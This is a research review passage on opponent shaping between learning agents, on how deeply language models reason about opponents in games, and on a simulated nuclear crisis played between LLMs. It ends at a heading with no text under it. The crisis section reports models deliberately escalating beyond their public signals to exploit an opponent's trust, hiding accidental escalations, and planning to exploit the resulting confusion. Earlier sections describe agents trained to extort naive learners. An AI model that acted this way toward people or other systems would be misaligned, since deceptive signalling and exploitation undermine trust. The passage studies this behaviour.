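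### From extortion to cooperation

Two extorters can learn to cooperate if they keep learning while playing each other. Each faces an opponent that rewards cooperation a little, so each can raise its payoff by cooperating more. Meulemans and colleagues trained two agents to extort naive learners and then let them learn from playing each other, and both became cooperative.

But a group of only such agents couldn't escape mutual defection. None of them could watch another learn over a series of matches, so they had no evidence that a conditional offer to cooperate would change anyone's behavior. In a mixed group, agents that began by always defecting learned to cooperate. They had reason to switch from defection to extortion when playing naive learners, and from extortion to cooperation when playing each other.

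This explanation also fits two earlier results. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS agents against naive learners, then gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents, a schedule inspired by cognitive hierarchy. The resulting pairs averaged −1.01, almost full cooperation. LOLA agents also cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when they simulate only a few of the opponent's learning steps. The simulated learner starts from the real opponent's current strategy and stays close to it, so it still resembles another extorter. With many simulated steps, the simulated learner becomes an ordinary naive learner, and LOLA agents learn only to extort. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, LOLA agents that simulated many steps earned little from each other, although one trained with 20 steps extorted a new naive learner.

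They also tested COALA-PG in a small video game in which two players pick apples, clean a river so that more apples grow, and can briefly freeze each other. Trained in a mixed group, COALA-PG agents froze each other less often and shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by other methods. They left more of the cleaning to naive learners, but those learners still earned more than they did against agents trained by the other methods.

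The evidence for the mixed-group route is still tentative. Lee and colleagues reimplemented COALA-PG without the original code, which is not public. Their version extorted naive learners as expected but did not reproduce the cooperation in a mixed group.

### Learning within a single game

Weis, Meulemans and colleagues found that the naive learners don't have to be separate agents. They trained sequence models on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other whether they were trained with the self-predicting method described earlier or a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

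When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended in mutual defection. The same happened when they kept the fixed strategies but told each agent at the start who its opponent was.

Their explanation is that an agent facing unknown opponents has to work out during the game whom it is playing and adjust. This makes it a naive learner within each game, and so open to extortion, even though its network weights don't change until later. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to adjust, so an extorter has no adjustment to exploit.

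Weis and colleagues tested this explanation one step at a time:

- They trained an agent only on fixed strategies. It learned to identify each one and switch to the best response within the game.
- They froze that agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first. It earned about 0.9 a round with the self-predicting method and 1.25 with the standard one, where mutual cooperation pays 1.
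- They let two of these extorters train against each other, and both became more cooperative.

The last step was unreliable with the standard algorithm, since some pairs later returned to mutual defection. For the self-predicting agents, removing the fixed strategies also meant replacing their initial training data, so that comparison changed two things at once.

### Shaping between language models

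In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model could shape another. Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and learned by reinforcement learning. The naive agent's prompt gave the rules and the last round's moves, and it updated its weights after every 20-round match. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of all outcomes, and it updated only after five matches, by which time its opponent had changed several times.

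The table gives average payoffs per round after training. The baseline is two naive learners.

| Game | Baseline | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cut its own cooperation in stages, slowly enough that the opponent went on cooperating for a payoff of 0.10. The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. In chicken, two naive learners always settled with one going straight and the other swerving, and the shaper made sure it was the one going straight by becoming aggressive early in training. These results held when Segura and colleagues started the opponents with different habits. Giving a naive learner a summary of past moves did not produce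 the same effect, so the shaper's advantage didn't come from the extra information alone.

Shaping helped both sides in the stag hunt. Nine out of ten baseline pairs settled on the worse equilibrium, while every pair with a shaper reached the better one. Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff. The shaper then led its opponent to cooperate, and the opponent's payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

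These experiments pair shapers only with naive learners, so they can't show how two language-model shapers would influence each other. The agents were also limited to naming a move, whereas real language-model agents could bargain, promise or threaten in words.

### An update rule found by training

M-FOS and SHAPER store what they learn about shaping in a network that plays the game. Lee and colleagues instead trained a network as a learning rule that trains a separate player. After each match, their system, DUOS, takes its own record of the moves and payoffs as input and computes how much to change its probability of cooperating in each situation. It has no access to the opponent's strategy, payoffs or learning rule. During training, play against copies of itself received 40 percent of the weight, play against naive learners received another 40 percent, and the rest went to play against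 opponents that nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect. Later rounds added opponents trained to exploit DUOS.

In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner each began by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches, the learner was cooperating in 92.9 percent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 percent. To test whether DUOS's final strategy alone could produce this result, Lee and colleagues replayed the series with that strategy fixed from the first match. The learner then cooperated only 14.1 percent of the time, so DUOS had shaped it by changing strategy over the series.

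Two copies of DUOS, by contrast, cooperated with each other in 99.8 percent of rounds by the end, and copies from separate training runs behaved similarly. But whenever DUOS trained against a copy, Lee and colleagues scored both on the pair's average payoff. Each had a direct stake in the other's success, so this isn't quite cooperation between selfish agents. The shared score probably also explains why a version trained only against copies learned to cooperate, while Meulemans and colleagues' agents, each scored on its own payoff, needed a mixed group.

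In chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. DUOS played this game using the rule it had learned from the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS and SHAPER, which had practiced only on naive learners, went straight, and DUOS did not yield to them. DUOS averaged 0.11 against M-FOS, which averaged 0.30. Every outcome except a crash pays the two drivers a combined total of at least 5, so they must have crashed in more than nine rounds out of ten.

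A naive learner did better by giving way to M-FOS, earning 0.98 to M-FOS's 3.91. When Lee and colleagues retrained DUOS on chicken itself, it also learned to yield, and its payoff against M-FOS rose to 0.98. But yielding made DUOS far easier to exploit, and it fell from first to third in a tournament of six because its rivals gained more than it did. Refusing to yield also carried a fairly small penalty in this version of the game, since a crash scored only 1 point less than being the only player to swerve.

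### Why some pairs cooperate and others crash

The table sets the main results for pairs of shapers side by side. Payoffs are averages per round.

| Pair | Game | Opponents during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and M-FOS | Prisoner's dilemma | Naive learners, then each other | −1.01 each (full cooperation: −1) |
| Weis and colleagues' agents | Prisoner's dilemma | Half each other, half fixed strategies | Cooperation |
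| DUOS and a copy | Prisoner's dilemma | Copies, naive learners and others | 99.8% cooperation by the end |
| DUOS and a copy | Chicken | As above, in the prisoner's dilemma | 2.92 each (both swerve: 3) |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | Chicken | Naive learners, then each other | −0.01 each (crash: −100) |
| LOLA and LOLA | Chicken | None; each assumes a naive learner | −85.96 each (crash: −100) |
| DUOS and M-FOS | Chicken | DUOS as above; M-FOS naive learners only | 0.11 and 0.30 (crash: 0) |

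The training population seems to matter most. M-FOS agents that had trained against each other almost never crashed when the penalty for a crash was 100. The M-FOS agents in Lee and colleagues' tournament used the same method but had trained only against naive learners, which always gave way in the end, so they had never faced an opponent that wouldn't. LOLA has a similar flaw because it assumes its opponent is a naive learner. When M-FOS trained against LOLA, it learned to swerve because LOLA drove straight ahead after its first update. M-FOS came out ahead only when it could also choose its opening strategy and so influence LOLA before that update.

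The game determines how much this mistake costs. M-FOS and SHAPER, trained separately for each game on naive learners, give a fairly clean comparison.

| Game | If both cooperate | M-FOS and a naive learner | M-FOS and SHAPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 3.88 and 1.08 | 1.42 and 1.35 |
| Chicken | 3 each | 3.91 and 0.98 | 0.06 and 0.26 |
| Stag hunt | 4 each | 3.93 and 3.94 | 3.97 and 3.97 |

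In the stag hunt, a shaper does best by getting its opponent to hunt the stag with it, so two shapers have the same goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that each try to exploit the other end up close to mutual defection, where each receives a payoff of 1. They can still learn to cooperate more, because an extorter has to offer some cooperation and both sides gain by offering more. In chicken, a shaper offers no cooperation and goes straight until the other driver learns to swerve, which can't work for both drivers.

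Similarity between the agents matters less than the DUOS copies suggest. In chicken, LOLA agents crash into their own copies. But DUOS and a version of LOLA that estimates its opponent's strategy averaged 2.44 and 2.54 against each other, so they can't have crashed often, even though their designs are very different. The DUOS copies were helped by having practiced on each other with a shared score, which two rival developers would be unlikely to arrange.

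Nearly all of this evidence comes from games with two players and two moves, where a complete strategy is often just five probabilities. Some shaping methods have worked in larger settings. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy with five companies and three investors facing a century of climate risk. Agents trained this way ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners. But private and shared interests conflicted in the simulation only after Duque and colleagues made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective. DUOS, however, stopped shaping even in the small Coin Game, where the rule it discovered was almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning.

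## How many steps language models reason about an opponent

A language model can reason about an opponent without first playing thousands of practice games. Its training text includes a great deal about strategy, and it can write out its reasoning before it moves. The steps it takes are hard to count, though, because different depths of reasoning can lead to the same choice and because a model may recall the answer to a famous game instead of working it out.

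### Reading depth from a choice

Researchers often use the guessing game to measure how many steps a model reasons. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) counts steps down from 50, as studies of people do. But the count depends on the starting point. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave the game to Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.4 at every randomness setting. Counting from 50, that is less than one step. But 44.4 is also two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so counting from 100 gives two steps. A player taking those steps would first see that guesses above 66.7 make no sense, and then that guesses above 44.4 make no sense if everyone else has seen this too.

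Zhang and Sarkar propose a condition that a game must meet before anyone can read depth from it. A game has *level-K distinguishability* if no two levels from 0 to K choose the same action:

aⱼ ≠ aₖ whenever 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

K is always smaller than the number of different actions played across the levels. A game with two actions can therefore separate at most two levels, which rules out assurance, chicken and inspection. For example, an agent that strikes in assurance could be at any level.

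Games with many actions can also fail to distinguish levels of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar's example is a simplified version of a negotiation game from *K-Level Reasoning* (2024), which introduced a way of prompting models to reason recursively. Two agents each demand part of a pool of items, and both get what they asked for if the demands are compatible. The best response to any demand is to claim everything that remains. A level-1 agent therefore claims whatever the level-0 agent left, and a level-2 agent, responding to level 1, makes the same demand as level 0.

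Zhang and Sarkar designed a new game that avoids this. Five players sit in a ring, and each names a number from 1 to 20 and earns that amount. A player earns 10 more for naming exactly 3 less than the left neighbor, and 3 more for naming exactly 7 above the right neighbor. Level 0 ignores the bonuses and names 20. Level 1 expects 20 from both neighbors, so it names 17 and earns 27. Level 2 names 14 and level 3 names 11. Level 4 expects 11 from both neighbors. Naming 8 would earn 18 with the large bonus, naming 20 would earn 20 with no bonus, and naming 18 earns 21 with the small bonus, so level 4 jumps up to 18. The full sequence is

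20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13

and level 10 returns to 20.

The jumps expose a shortcut. A model could work out the first step and then keep subtracting 3 without simulating anybody, but it would then name 8 at level 4. The shortcut works almost everywhere in the other three games that Zhang and Sarkar used:

- **11–20 game, modified.** Players ask for 50 to 70. Asking for exactly 2 less than the other earns an extra 24, and asking for 1 less earns an extra 8. The levels ask for 70, 68, 66 and so on.
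- **All-pay auction.** Both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12. A tie gives each player 6. The levels bid 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- **Demand game.** Two players each demand 1 to 20 from a prize of 20. If the demands exceed 20 in total, the lower one still gets 80 percent of what it asked for and the higher one gets nothing. The levels demand 20, 19, 18 and so on.

### When the opponent's level is given

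Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In some trials the prompt gave the opponent's level, which ranged from 0 to 9, and the right reply was one level higher. In the others, the models had only the 30 past moves to work from. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the models chose the action the study scored as correct. "Within one" also counts actions one level too high or too low. Ranges run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

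| Game | Level given: Sonnet | Level given: other three | Level given: within one, all four | 30 past moves: exact | 30 past moves: within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20, modified | 49 | 89–91 | 96–100 | 81–91 | 81–91 |
| All-pay auction | 54 | 88–93 | 96–100 | 10–18 | 78–90 |
| Demand game | 49 | 84–88 | 89–94 | 1–3 | 1–6 |
| Ring | 41 | 71–87 | 81–98 | 55–66 | 56–71 |

When told which level to use, three of the four models were usually right even in the ring game, so they can't have relied on repeating the first step. Gemma began to fail only at levels 9 and 10. People rarely go beyond two steps, but nobody told them how far to go, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Models seem to stop much earlier when they choose their own depth. Teo cites a 2025 finding by Alekseenko and colleagues that frontier models guessed around 18 in guessing games where people guess around 37. In the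 two-thirds version, 18 is between two and three steps down from 50.

Once the target passed level 4, Sonnet tended to stop one step short and choose the same action as its opponent. In the modified 11–20 game, for example, a level-5 opponent asks for 60. The best reply is 58, which earns 82. Asking for 60 earns only 60, less than the 70 a player can get by ignoring the opponent completely.

To find out where such errors arise, Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extract the chain of actions that each model wrote down while reasoning. From these chains, they traced Sonnet's errors to miscounting the levels rather than to its best responses. The prompt may have contributed, because it described the shallower opponents in words, such as "a deeply strategic thinker", but named the level of the deeper ones. The wording changed exactly where Sonnet began to fall short, so the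 experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of wording.

### When the model has to infer the level

The fall in accuracy with past moves looks like a failure to infer the opponent's depth, but part of it probably comes from the scoring. The 30 moves contain deliberate noise. The opponent favors the action for its level but sometimes picks others, with better-paying ones more likely. The study still scored a model against an opponent that never deviates. With the noise formula behind the results in the table, other replies often pay more:

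| Game | Opponent's level | Reply scored as correct | Its average payoff | Another reply | Its average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction | 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 6 | 4.9 |
| Demand game | 4 | 15 | 5.6 | 12 | 8.9 |
| Ring | 2 | 11 | 17.7 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 11–20, modified | 9 | 50 | 68.3 | 70 | 70.0 |

In the auction, a level-4 opponent bids 4 only 63 percent of the time and bids 5 in most of the other rounds, so paying one more to beat both bids is worthwhile. The best reply is one step above the "correct" one for opponents at levels 1 to 8, which may explain why the models were so often within one level but so rarely exact. In the 11–20 game, the noise usually leaves the best reply unchanged, and accuracy stayed high. The main exception was the deepest opponent, which models usually identified almost perfectly before asking for 70 in 64 out of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar treat this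 as falling back on the level-0 choice, but 70 also pays more than the "correct" reply.

So the low scores don't show that the models misjudged their opponents. The noisier histories provide better evidence of a problem, because the models' stated beliefs there no longer matched their actions at any depth of reasoning. But the moves in those histories also carry less information about the opponent's level.

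Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether a model's written reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice. All four models were more accurate in trials where it did. Sonnet was right in 40 percent of these trials and 19 percent of the others, and DeepSeek in 21 percent and 10 percent. This doesn't show that thinking about the opponent's beliefs made the models more accurate, because they may do it more often when the history is easy to read. Sonnet reasoned this way least often, in 6 percent of trials compared with DeepSeek's 66 percent, but its overall accuracy works out slightly higher than that of the other three models.

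*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measured directly whether models could identify an opponent's type, which avoids the problem of scoring by action. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated two-action games against an opponent of one of two types. Sobotka and colleagues asked the models which type it was and also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the answer from the models' internal activity. When the types differed only in how often they chose each action, the probes were right more than 75 percent of the time for the larger models. When those frequencies also depended on the color of the round, accuracy fell below 65 percent. In the hardest version, the types differed in their payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would play in equilibrium and compare that with the opponent's past actions. Accuracy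 there was no better, and was sometimes close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The models could do the separate parts of this task but had trouble combining them.

The models also made poor use of what they had inferred. In about 95 percent of games, they would have earned more by choosing the best response to the belief that the probe found. Llama's choices improved on random play by only about a third as much as the best possible play would have. This seems to conflict with Zhang and Sarkar's finding that models act on their stated beliefs. The results probably differ because Sobotka and colleagues told their models to answer with a single letter, while Zhang and Sarkar's models could reason at length before choosing.

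Longer records did not solve the problem. By round 10 of the repeated games, the changes in the models' internal beliefs matched Bayes's rule less than half as well as at the start. The probes recovered the opponent's first and latest moves most easily and had the most trouble with those in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an adversary could exploit this by establishing a pattern early, departing from it in the middle and returning to it near the end.

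A model may also act well without identifying its opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model recognized a randomly playing opponent only 26 percent of the time but chose the best action 87 percent of the time, because constant defection was a safe reply. Against tit-for-tat, the model was wrong about its opponent in almost half of the rounds, which mattered because it learned to cooperate when it had identified the opponent correctly.

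### Adjusting during a repeated game

Teo's agents hardly adjusted their contributions over a ten-round public goods game played in groups of four. Each player receives 20 tokens a round, and every token put into the shared pot returns 0.4 to each member of the group, so a player loses 0.6 on every token it contributes. People start by giving about half their tokens and then cut back by an average of 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly at every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

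Teo concludes that each model retrieves a fixed level of reasoning for a type of game and keeps it throughout. The game doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it fails the distinguishability condition. In a single round, contributing nothing is the best response to anything the others do, so a selfish player contributes nothing whether it reasons at level 1 or level 5. The flat contributions show that the models didn't adapt, but a fixed level of reasoning is only one possible cause.

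In a second test, when Teo included the others' average contribution in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model raised its own by about half a token or more for each extra token of theirs, much as people do. It did not make the same adjustment from round to round. It also gave more when the game had no fixed end, yet it usually kept contributing in a round announced as the last. Contributing in the last round may be a limit of small or older models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models, including more capable ones, defected in the last round.

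*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports that people also adjust more than models in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. The models used human rules of thumb, such as switching after a bad result, but applied them more rigidly than people do.

When models do improve with experience, they may be following a trend rather than reasoning about other agents. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this with GPT-5 and Qwen3-Plus in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*. In their game, fifty agents each decide whether to join a project. An agent that joins gets its private value plus a bonus for every participant, minus a price that everyone can see. In equilibrium, an agent joins if its value is above a cutoff that depends only on the current price, so the order of earlier prices shouldn't matter.

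When prices rose steadily and the bonus was small, three rounds of history reduced GPT-5's typical distance from equilibrium from 6.2 participants to 0.8. When prices jumped up and down, the distance fell only from 15.9 to 7.3. Tripling the bonus, which makes other agents' choices more important, left a larger distance in both cases. Liu and colleagues read this as a sign that the agents mostly extend statistical patterns.

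Their own data include a case that fits less well. In another sequence of prices without a steady trend, history reduced the distance from 17.2 to 3.3. The equilibrium is also a questionable standard here, because past rounds are irrelevant only if everyone already plays it, and these agents didn't. An agent that reasoned well about the other 49 would consider how many had joined before.

### Remembered games

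A model can also appear to reason deeply because it has seen the game before. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on textbook games and then on unnamed zero-sum games with random payoffs. The model solved the textbook games perfectly. On the random ones, it came close to an equilibrium in 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five, even though only one of four attempts at each game had to succeed. Picking the action with the best worst case would have succeeded in 72, 74 and 28 percent, respectively. Showing the model three solved examples reduced its score on two-action games from 34 to 10 percent.

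This was a small model that had to answer in a strict data format. A larger one, Qwen3-32B, produced a valid answer only 8 percent of the time, so the test is weak evidence of how well it reasons. The small model also learned from training on solved games with two or three actions, after which it succeeded on 61 percent of games with five. Finding an equilibrium is also harder than finding the individual best responses in a level-k calculation, which Zhang and Sarkar's models handled well.

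Other evidence suggests that models do more than recall. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe and Nim by describing the same rules in different words. The models, which included GPT-5 nano, GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5, mostly played about as well as before. But their reasoning often named the hidden game, so they could still have used what they remembered. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models played prisoner's dilemma tournaments in very different styles. It argues that this wouldn't happen if they were only remembering, because they have presumably been trained on the same literature. But other differences in training could also produce different styles.

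Changing a game's payoffs is a stricter test than changing its wording, because the remembered answer becomes wrong. Zhang and Sarkar report that when Georgousis and colleagues did this in 2026, models kept playing the familiar strategy after the equilibrium had moved. This is why Zhang and Sarkar altered the payoffs of the 11–20 game. In a crisis, a model that made this mistake might recognize a standoff as chicken and swerve or go straight by habit, even though the stakes had made it a different game.

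### Prompting and training for recursion

The first attempts to make models reason recursively gave them a procedure to follow. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), one call to a model predicts the opponent's action, and a fresh call works out the best response to it. A single call also did well in the small games tested. *K-Level Reasoning* extends the idea to any depth by having the model simulate opponents at successively higher levels.

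*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model build a picture of the particular opponent it faces. After each round, the model suggests what beliefs might have led the opponent to act as it did, given what it saw. The system stores these links between observations, beliefs and actions in a graph, keeps the ones that recur, and saves correct predictions as examples for later rounds. Cao and colleagues compared the methods using GPT-4o in three games. In one, players try to guess 80 percent of the group's average. In another, they bid for the water they need to survive. The third is a word game in which players try to work out who among them holds a different word. SOM won the word game more often than the other methods did. The table covers the other two games.

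| Method | Guessing game: average win rate | Guessing game: against mixed opponents | Auction: average rounds survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 0.08 | 0.07 | 5.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.35 | 0.36 | 5.8 |
| K-Level Reasoning | 0.45 | 0.42 | 7.1 |
| SOM | 0.53 | 0.64 | 7.8 |

K-Level Reasoning had a slightly higher win rate than SOM against the plain model (0.84 to 0.80). SOM's biggest lead in the guessing game came against a mixture of opponents that reasoned in different ways, where no single assumption about depth fits. When Cao and colleagues added SOM's parts one at a time, the guesses about the opponent's intermediate beliefs raised the win rate most, from 0.19 to 0.51. GPT-4o is now an old model, and these methods may add less to newer ones that reason at length without being prompted to.

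*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reason recursively about its opponent. Before each move, the model writes down what its opponent was trying to do, what the opponent expects it to do, what it intends to do, and how the opponent will reply. Training rewards claims about the opponent that match the opponent's own written reasoning and next move. Scores rose by an average of 22.1 percent across several games. In a simple form of poker, they rose from about 70 to above 90 out of 100. The model also improved, though by less, at harder games it hadn't practiced.

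In the cooperative card game where He and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, asking the model to reason recursively did not by itself improve on the baselines. The gain came from checking the model's predictions against the opponent's actual reasoning. This fits the other evidence that models of this generation can follow up to ten steps of recursion when told the opponent's level, but are much less reliable at inferring how an opponent reasons from its behavior. Strat-Reasoner narrows this gap by training with access to the opponent's private reasoning. A rival's system would not provide that access, and it might choose its visible moves to suggest the wrong depth of reasoning.

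## Language models as opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises

In most tests of how deeply a language model reasons, the model makes a single move against a scripted opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead had two models play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers for up to 40 turns. Every turn, each model forecast the other's next move, knowing the other was doing the same. This is probably the closest anyone has come to an experiment on two AI systems modeling each other in a crisis.

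### How the simulation works

Payne used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One model led Alpha, which had 1,944 warheads, better technology and a cautious young president. The other led Beta, which had 347 warheads, a much larger army and a premier whom the prompt described as unpredictable. Nine games had no deadline apart from the 40-turn limit. The other 12 had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

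Each turn, both sides went through the same three steps before either saw what the other had chosen:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed whether its opponent could be believed, how well it was predicting the opponent, and how well the opponent was predicting it.
2. **Forecast.** It named the opponent's next action and gave its confidence as high, medium or low.
3. **Decision.** It issued a public signal of what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match.

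The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each action had a number, but the models saw only its description. All-out conventional war was 100, an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" was 125, a limited nuclear strike was 450, a threat to destroy major cities was 850, and full nuclear war was 1,000. The side whose action had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points ended the game.

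Payne describes much of the models' reasoning about each other as unprompted. But the reflection step explicitly requires each model to assess how well its opponent predicts it, so the games can't show whether the models would have considered this on their own.

### How well the models predicted each other

The table shows how each model did. A positive bias means opponents escalated further than the model had forecast. The win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

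| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average bias, in points | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Signals within 50 points of the action | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Payne's main text presents the forecast errors as results for the games without deadlines, but the appendix gives the same figures for the whole tournament. The errors are also hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. An error of 85 points is larger than the difference between recalling an ambassador and bombing bases deep inside enemy territory, but smaller than one step among the nuclear strikes. GPT-5.2's figure also makes its forecasts look more accurate than they were, because about 80 of its 280 or so forecasts came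 from the 40-turn game against its own copy, in which neither side went above 125.

Overall, the models' actions matched their signals about 70 percent of the time. Claude's reliability depended on the stakes. Below 200 points, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Between 200 and 500, it went further than it had signaled 70 percent of the time, and above 500, 60 percent of the time. Its opponents had a record of this but did not adjust.

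How much this deceived anyone depends on when the opponent saw the signal, and Payne describes the timing in two ways. In one passage, the opponent decides whether to trust a signal before it sees the action. In another, it sees neither until the following turn. If the second description is right, a false signal can affect only the sender's reputation, because the opponent sees it too late to be misled about the current move.

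### How a good opponent model failed at the deadline

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. Its average action was 78, well within conventional war, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, its average action rose to 200 and it won six of eight games.

GPT-5.2's opponents often made sensible forecasts based on what it had done earlier in the same game. In a 15-turn race for mineral deposits, Claude observed that GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it signaled for five turns, each time choosing a major conventional operation. Claude concluded that GPT-5.2 had "no incentive to de-escalate or change tactics" and forecast that it would do the same again. But GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, and it launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

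A simple calculation shows why restraint can end so suddenly. Suppose a losing side values victory at 10 and defeat at 0, and subtracts 4 for using nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike would win the game 70 percent of the time, so its expected value is 7 − 4, or 3. With many turns left, the side might have a 40 percent chance of recovering by conventional means, which is worth 4, so it holds back. Because it can still strike later, it has reason to keep waiting even as its chances of recovery shrink, unless it is about to be knocked out. On the last turn, waiting is worth nothing, so the side strikes for an expected value of 3.

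The side's preferences never changed, but a record of its moves would show restraint on every turn until the last. An opponent that predicts from this record will be right until the last turn, which decides the game. To foresee the strike, it has to model what the other side wants and recalculate that side's best response as time runs out. The prompts stated the deadline, so the models had the information to do this. Half of the 12 deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline.

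Gemini came closer to recognizing the danger. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, it noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic attack, but it still forecast only a nuclear threat (350). GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950). In another game, where defeat meant the fall of the government, Gemini reasoned that GPT-5.2 feared Gemini's nuclear superiority, so it decided to call GPT-5.2's bluff and forecast all-out conventional war (100). GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725).

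Payne takes this as evidence that a model can identify a risk without including it in its forecast. Part of the problem may be that the models had to forecast a single action. A model that estimated a 30 percent chance of a nuclear strike would still be right to name something milder as the most likely move. However, it should have taken that 30 percent into account when choosing its own action.

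Payne also suggests that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether it did so deliberately. There is little evidence of a plan. On the turn of the 725-point strike, GPT-5.2's public signal was also 725, so it wasn't pretending to hold back. Its private reasoning at other deadlines was about having no turns left, which is enough to explain the change.

Luck probably doesn't explain the change in GPT-5.2's results. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, all six of its wins would fall among the eight deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. But the deadline scenarios also had more alarming prompts, and Payne warns that the effect of time can't be fully separated from the rest of the scenario. One prompt stated that whichever side struck first would probably survive, and another that "all options must be considered" to avoid national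 annihilation. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

### Deception, poor self-control or accident

GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's repeated escalation beyond its signals to "poor self-calibration", reasoning that Claude either didn't realize how others would interpret its choices or couldn't control its own escalation. Payne interprets this as projection, with GPT-5.2 valuing consistency too much to consider that an opponent might choose to exceed its signals. Claude's private reasoning suggests that it did so on purpose. After one jump to a higher level, it wrote that the dramatic escalation exploited its opponent's expectation of restraint.

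GPT-5.2's mistake matters because it affects whether reassurance seems like a good response. Reassuring an opponent that lacks self-control might help, because it may be escalating out of fear or confusion, but reassuring one that is exploiting an expectation of restraint gives it more to exploit.

Still, lack of control was a reasonable hypothesis in this game. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The chance was 5 to 15 percent, depending on how much risk of miscalculation the acting model saw. Only that model learned that the escalation was an accident. There were 46 such accidents across 18 of the 21 games. They were too rare to explain why Claude exceeded most of its higher-level signals, but an opponent couldn't tell which excesses were deliberate.

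The models consistently interpreted each other's accidents as aggression. Models that had an accident were prompted to consider revealing it, but none ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. Some planned to exploit the confusion instead. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and that it could use this impression to secure its gains. An admission might not have helped much, since a deliberate attacker could make the same claim.

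Some of the models' assessments of their opponents did not come from watching them play. Payne says that the models' pictures of each other "emerged organically" and cites GPT-5.2's description of Gemini as prone to dramatic gestures and dangerously willing to take risks. But GPT-5.2 wrote this on the third turn, and it closely follows the intelligence briefing about Beta that Alpha's leader received. Similarly, Gemini wrote of using unpredictability as a tool, but the prompt for Beta's leader described this as the premier's style, and Claude wrote much the same when it played that role. However, Payne reports that each model's general pattern of behavior persisted whichever side it led.

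### Threats, credibility and concessions

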